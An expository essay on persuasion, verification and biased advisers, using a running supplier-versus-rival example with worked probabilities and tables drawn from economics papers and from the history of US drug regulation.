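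Whoever runs the tests may also choose where to run them, so the supplier might pick the warehouse with the oldest wiring. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which participants playing researchers could use private information to select a sample before presenting results to an evaluator. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted and always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, but the evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from the predictions. The managers could prevent the supplier from selecting a favourable site by choosing the site themselves or drawing it at random.

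### When cheaper checks leave people knowing less

Making it cheaper to check an adviser's research does not always make choosers better off, because the adviser may respond by doing less research. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) show this in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*. In their model, an adviser wants many choosers to accept something and pays for a public test. More revealing tests cost more. Each chooser sees the result and can then pay to learn the whole truth before deciding.

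Suppose the warehouse supplier wants many client companies to keep its system. The companies all think there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival's system is unsound. A company loses 1 if it switches to an unsound system or rejects a sound one. Each company's cost of finding out whether the rival's system is sound is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.625.

Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas imply that, for one possible cost of research, the supplier's best test clears the rival's system 60 per cent of the time, always correctly. The rest of the time, the test raises the probability that the system is unsound to one half, and 80 per cent of the companies then check for themselves. The formulas also imply that the supplier stops testing altogether if the highest cost of a check falls to 0.5.

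| | Checks cost up to 0.625 | Checks cost up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that check for themselves | 32% | 40% |
| Companies that end up knowing the truth | 92% | 40% |
| Companies that make the wrong choice | 4% | 12% |
| Average loss per company, including the cost of checks | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The test costs the supplier 0.132, where keeping every company is worth 1, so it is worth running only if it raises the share of companies that keep the old system by more than 13.2 percentage points. Before checks became cheaper, it raised the share from 6.4 to 24 per cent. With cheaper checks, every company would investigate after an unfavourable result, and the test would raise the share only from 8 to 20 per cent, which is too little to cover the cost.

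The supplier is also worse off, because its expected profit falls from 0.108 to 0.08. If a rule had required the supplier to run the same test as before, cheaper checks would have lowered the companies' average loss to 0.10.

This result holds only if the companies all require nearly the same probability before they keep the old system, and if research is expensive for the supplier, but not so expensive that the supplier would never have run the test. With the research cost in the example, the highest cost of a check must start between about 0.56 and 1.25 and fall to about 0.5. When research is cheaper for the adviser and the choosers are alike, Lukyanov and Safaryan find that cheaper checks never make the adviser reveal less.

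In another version, choosers may learn what others have found. For a given public test result, each chooser then has less reason to pay for a check, but on average all of them are better off because they save money. In every version, a check reveals the truth before anyone decides, but for an untested alternative, such a check may not exist at any price.

### Advisers with opposite interests

The managers could also listen to the rival, who wants the contract as much as the supplier does. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In the paper's analysis, the parties provide information that the listener can verify.

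In "Relying on the Information of Interested Parties" (1986), Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the listener is shrewd and knows which facts matter and what each party wants, because such a listener assumes that any evidence a party withholds is unfavorable to that party. Competition isn't generally enough to help a less shrewd or less informed listener. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for shrewdness and prior knowledge, because each side wants to reveal the facts the other would hide.

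A version of the numerical example shows how much the chooser's expected value depends on the evidence. Suppose the chooser thinks the alternative has a 0.4 probability of being sound. If the alternative is unsound, the supplier can prove it with probability *e*. If it is sound, the rival can prove that with the same probability. When nobody presents proof, a shrewd chooser draws the right conclusion from its absence, while a naive one draws none. The table shows each chooser's expected value.

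| Probability that evidence exists (*e*) | Naive chooser, supplier only | Shrewd chooser, supplier only | Either chooser, both advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

When evidence is certain to exist, a rival adviser helps a naive chooser a great deal but doesn't help a shrewd one. When evidence hardly ever exists, as is usual with an untested alternative, a rival is of little use to either. The supplier has no record of failures to show and the rival has no record of successes, so the managers hear unsupported claims from both, even though the two have opposite interests.

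Competition could still lead the parties to look for evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why hiring two people to argue opposite sides can be better than hiring one investigator to study both. Suppose the managers pay an investigator only if the findings change their plans. An investigator who has found a strong argument for the new system then has no incentive to find an equally strong one against it, because the two would cancel out and the investigator would not be paid. Advocates who are each paid for winning don't have this conflict.

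But rivalry can also weaken the incentive to search. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, study interest groups that gather evidence in secret and reveal only what helps them. Suppose the managers think the new system has a 0.6 probability of being sound and expect the supplier to find out the truth with probability 0.5. If only the supplier investigates and then presents nothing, the managers suspect that it is hiding good news about the rival. Their probability rises to

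0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75.

If the rival is equally likely to know the truth and also presents nothing, either side could be hiding something, and the probability stays at 0.6. The supplier then loses less by having nothing to show, so it has less reason to pay for research.

Lefebvre and Martimort conclude that opposed groups search harder when each specialises in a different question, although the groups would prefer to compete over the same one. They also cite work by Kartik and colleagues in which adding experts can reduce the effort each makes and leave the decision-maker worse off. The managers might therefore ask the supplier about performance under load and the rival about moving the data across. Dividing the questions helps only if the two can find evidence. If the supplier has a 10 per cent chance of learning the truth, its failure to present evidence raises the managers' probability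 only from 0.6 to 0.625.

The rival can offer compensation if it has no evidence. If it agreed to pay the managers 1 whenever its system turned out to be unsound, a trial could no longer leave them worse off than the old system would, and the supplier's warning would lose most of its influence. The managers would then have to worry about whether a new company could pay.

### How much proof a warning needs

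So far, an unsound alternative has cost the chooser 1. Suppose it costs 20, perhaps because a failed system would destroy the company's records. If *u* is the probability that the alternative is unsound, trying it is worth

(1 − *u*) × 1 − *u* × 20 = 1 − 21*u*.

The chooser should try it only if *u* is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Any warning that leaves the chance of unsoundness above that figure deserves attention, even if the chooser thinks the warning is probably false.

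Heeding warnings without proof of danger can prevent great harm. Suppose someone faces 100 alternatives, each with a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. If each sound alternative brings a gain of 1 and each unsound one a loss of 20, trying them all would bring an expected net loss of 110. Someone who demanded proof of danger before heeding a warning would therefore do much worse than someone who heeded every warning.

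The history of American drug regulation shows why legislators have placed the burden of proof on new products. Henry and Ottaviani recount that early in the twentieth century, companies could start selling a drug more or less when they liked. After about 106 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, Congress passed a law in 1938 that made companies submit safety data before selling a drug. Congress strengthened the regulator's powers again in 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada.

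The same caution makes false warnings work. Suppose a chooser thinks that an alternative has a 4 per cent chance of being unsound and would therefore try it. An adviser then warns against it. The chooser thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that this adviser always tells the truth, and that otherwise the adviser warns against everything. After the warning, the chance of unsoundness is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.8) ≈ 0.0495,

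which is just above 1/21. The chooser should therefore give up the alternative, although 95 per cent of such warnings are about sound ones. With a possible loss of 20, the adviser needs only a one in six chance of being honest for the warning to succeed. With a possible loss of 1, the chooser would have to be about 96 per cent sure of the adviser's honesty.

An adviser can also exaggerate the size of the harm. The managers need to be at least 50 per cent sure that a system is sound if the possible loss is 1, 95 per cent sure if it is 20, and 99 per cent sure if it is 100. A supplier who persuades them that the loss would be 100 may not have to argue about the probability. The managers should therefore ask for separate evidence about how bad a failure would be. Some of this evidence, such as whether backups would survive, may be available without a trial.

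Proving that an alternative is safe enough can be difficult. A chooser who starts with a 40 per cent chance of unsoundness would need four favourable reports from independent consultants who are each right 70 per cent of the time, because three would leave the chance at 5.0 per cent. If research is expensive, the people behind a good alternative may never get that far. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, strict standards of this kind can lead companies to abandon too many good drugs. When research costs enough, society can do better by letting the company decide when to submit its evidence, even though more harmful drugs then get through. (They count the company's profits as well as the patients' health.)

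A possible loss of 20 also changes the case for trials. If the chooser promised to test one warning in eleven, the expected value would be

0.6 − 0.4 × (20/11) ≈ −0.13,

which is worse than never trying anything new. The trials stop being worthwhile when an unsound alternative costs more than 16.5.

A larger penalty for exposed lies would reduce the number of trials needed. If the adviser lost 15 instead of 10, one trial in 31 would be enough, and the chooser's expected value would be 0.34. If the adviser lost 20, a 10 per cent chance of exposure would prevent lying without any trials. But penalties this large would deter honest advisers who might be mistaken.

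The chooser can also ask for evidence that is easier to produce when the warning is honest. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, analyses legal rules that base a party's fine on the evidence it presents, when how hard that evidence is to produce depends on how the party behaved. Such rules can deter bad behaviour even if the evidence can be faked. He argues that evidence nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice, even when it is available.

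The managers could adapt this idea by asking the supplier for the dated test reports and engineers' notes behind its warning. Suppose a supplier that did the work can assemble these records for 0.1, while one that did nothing would have to spend 2.5 to forge them. The contract is worth 2, so forging them would lose money. But an honest engineer with only a well-founded suspicion would also lack these records, and when the possible loss is 20, the managers may need to listen to the engineer anyway.
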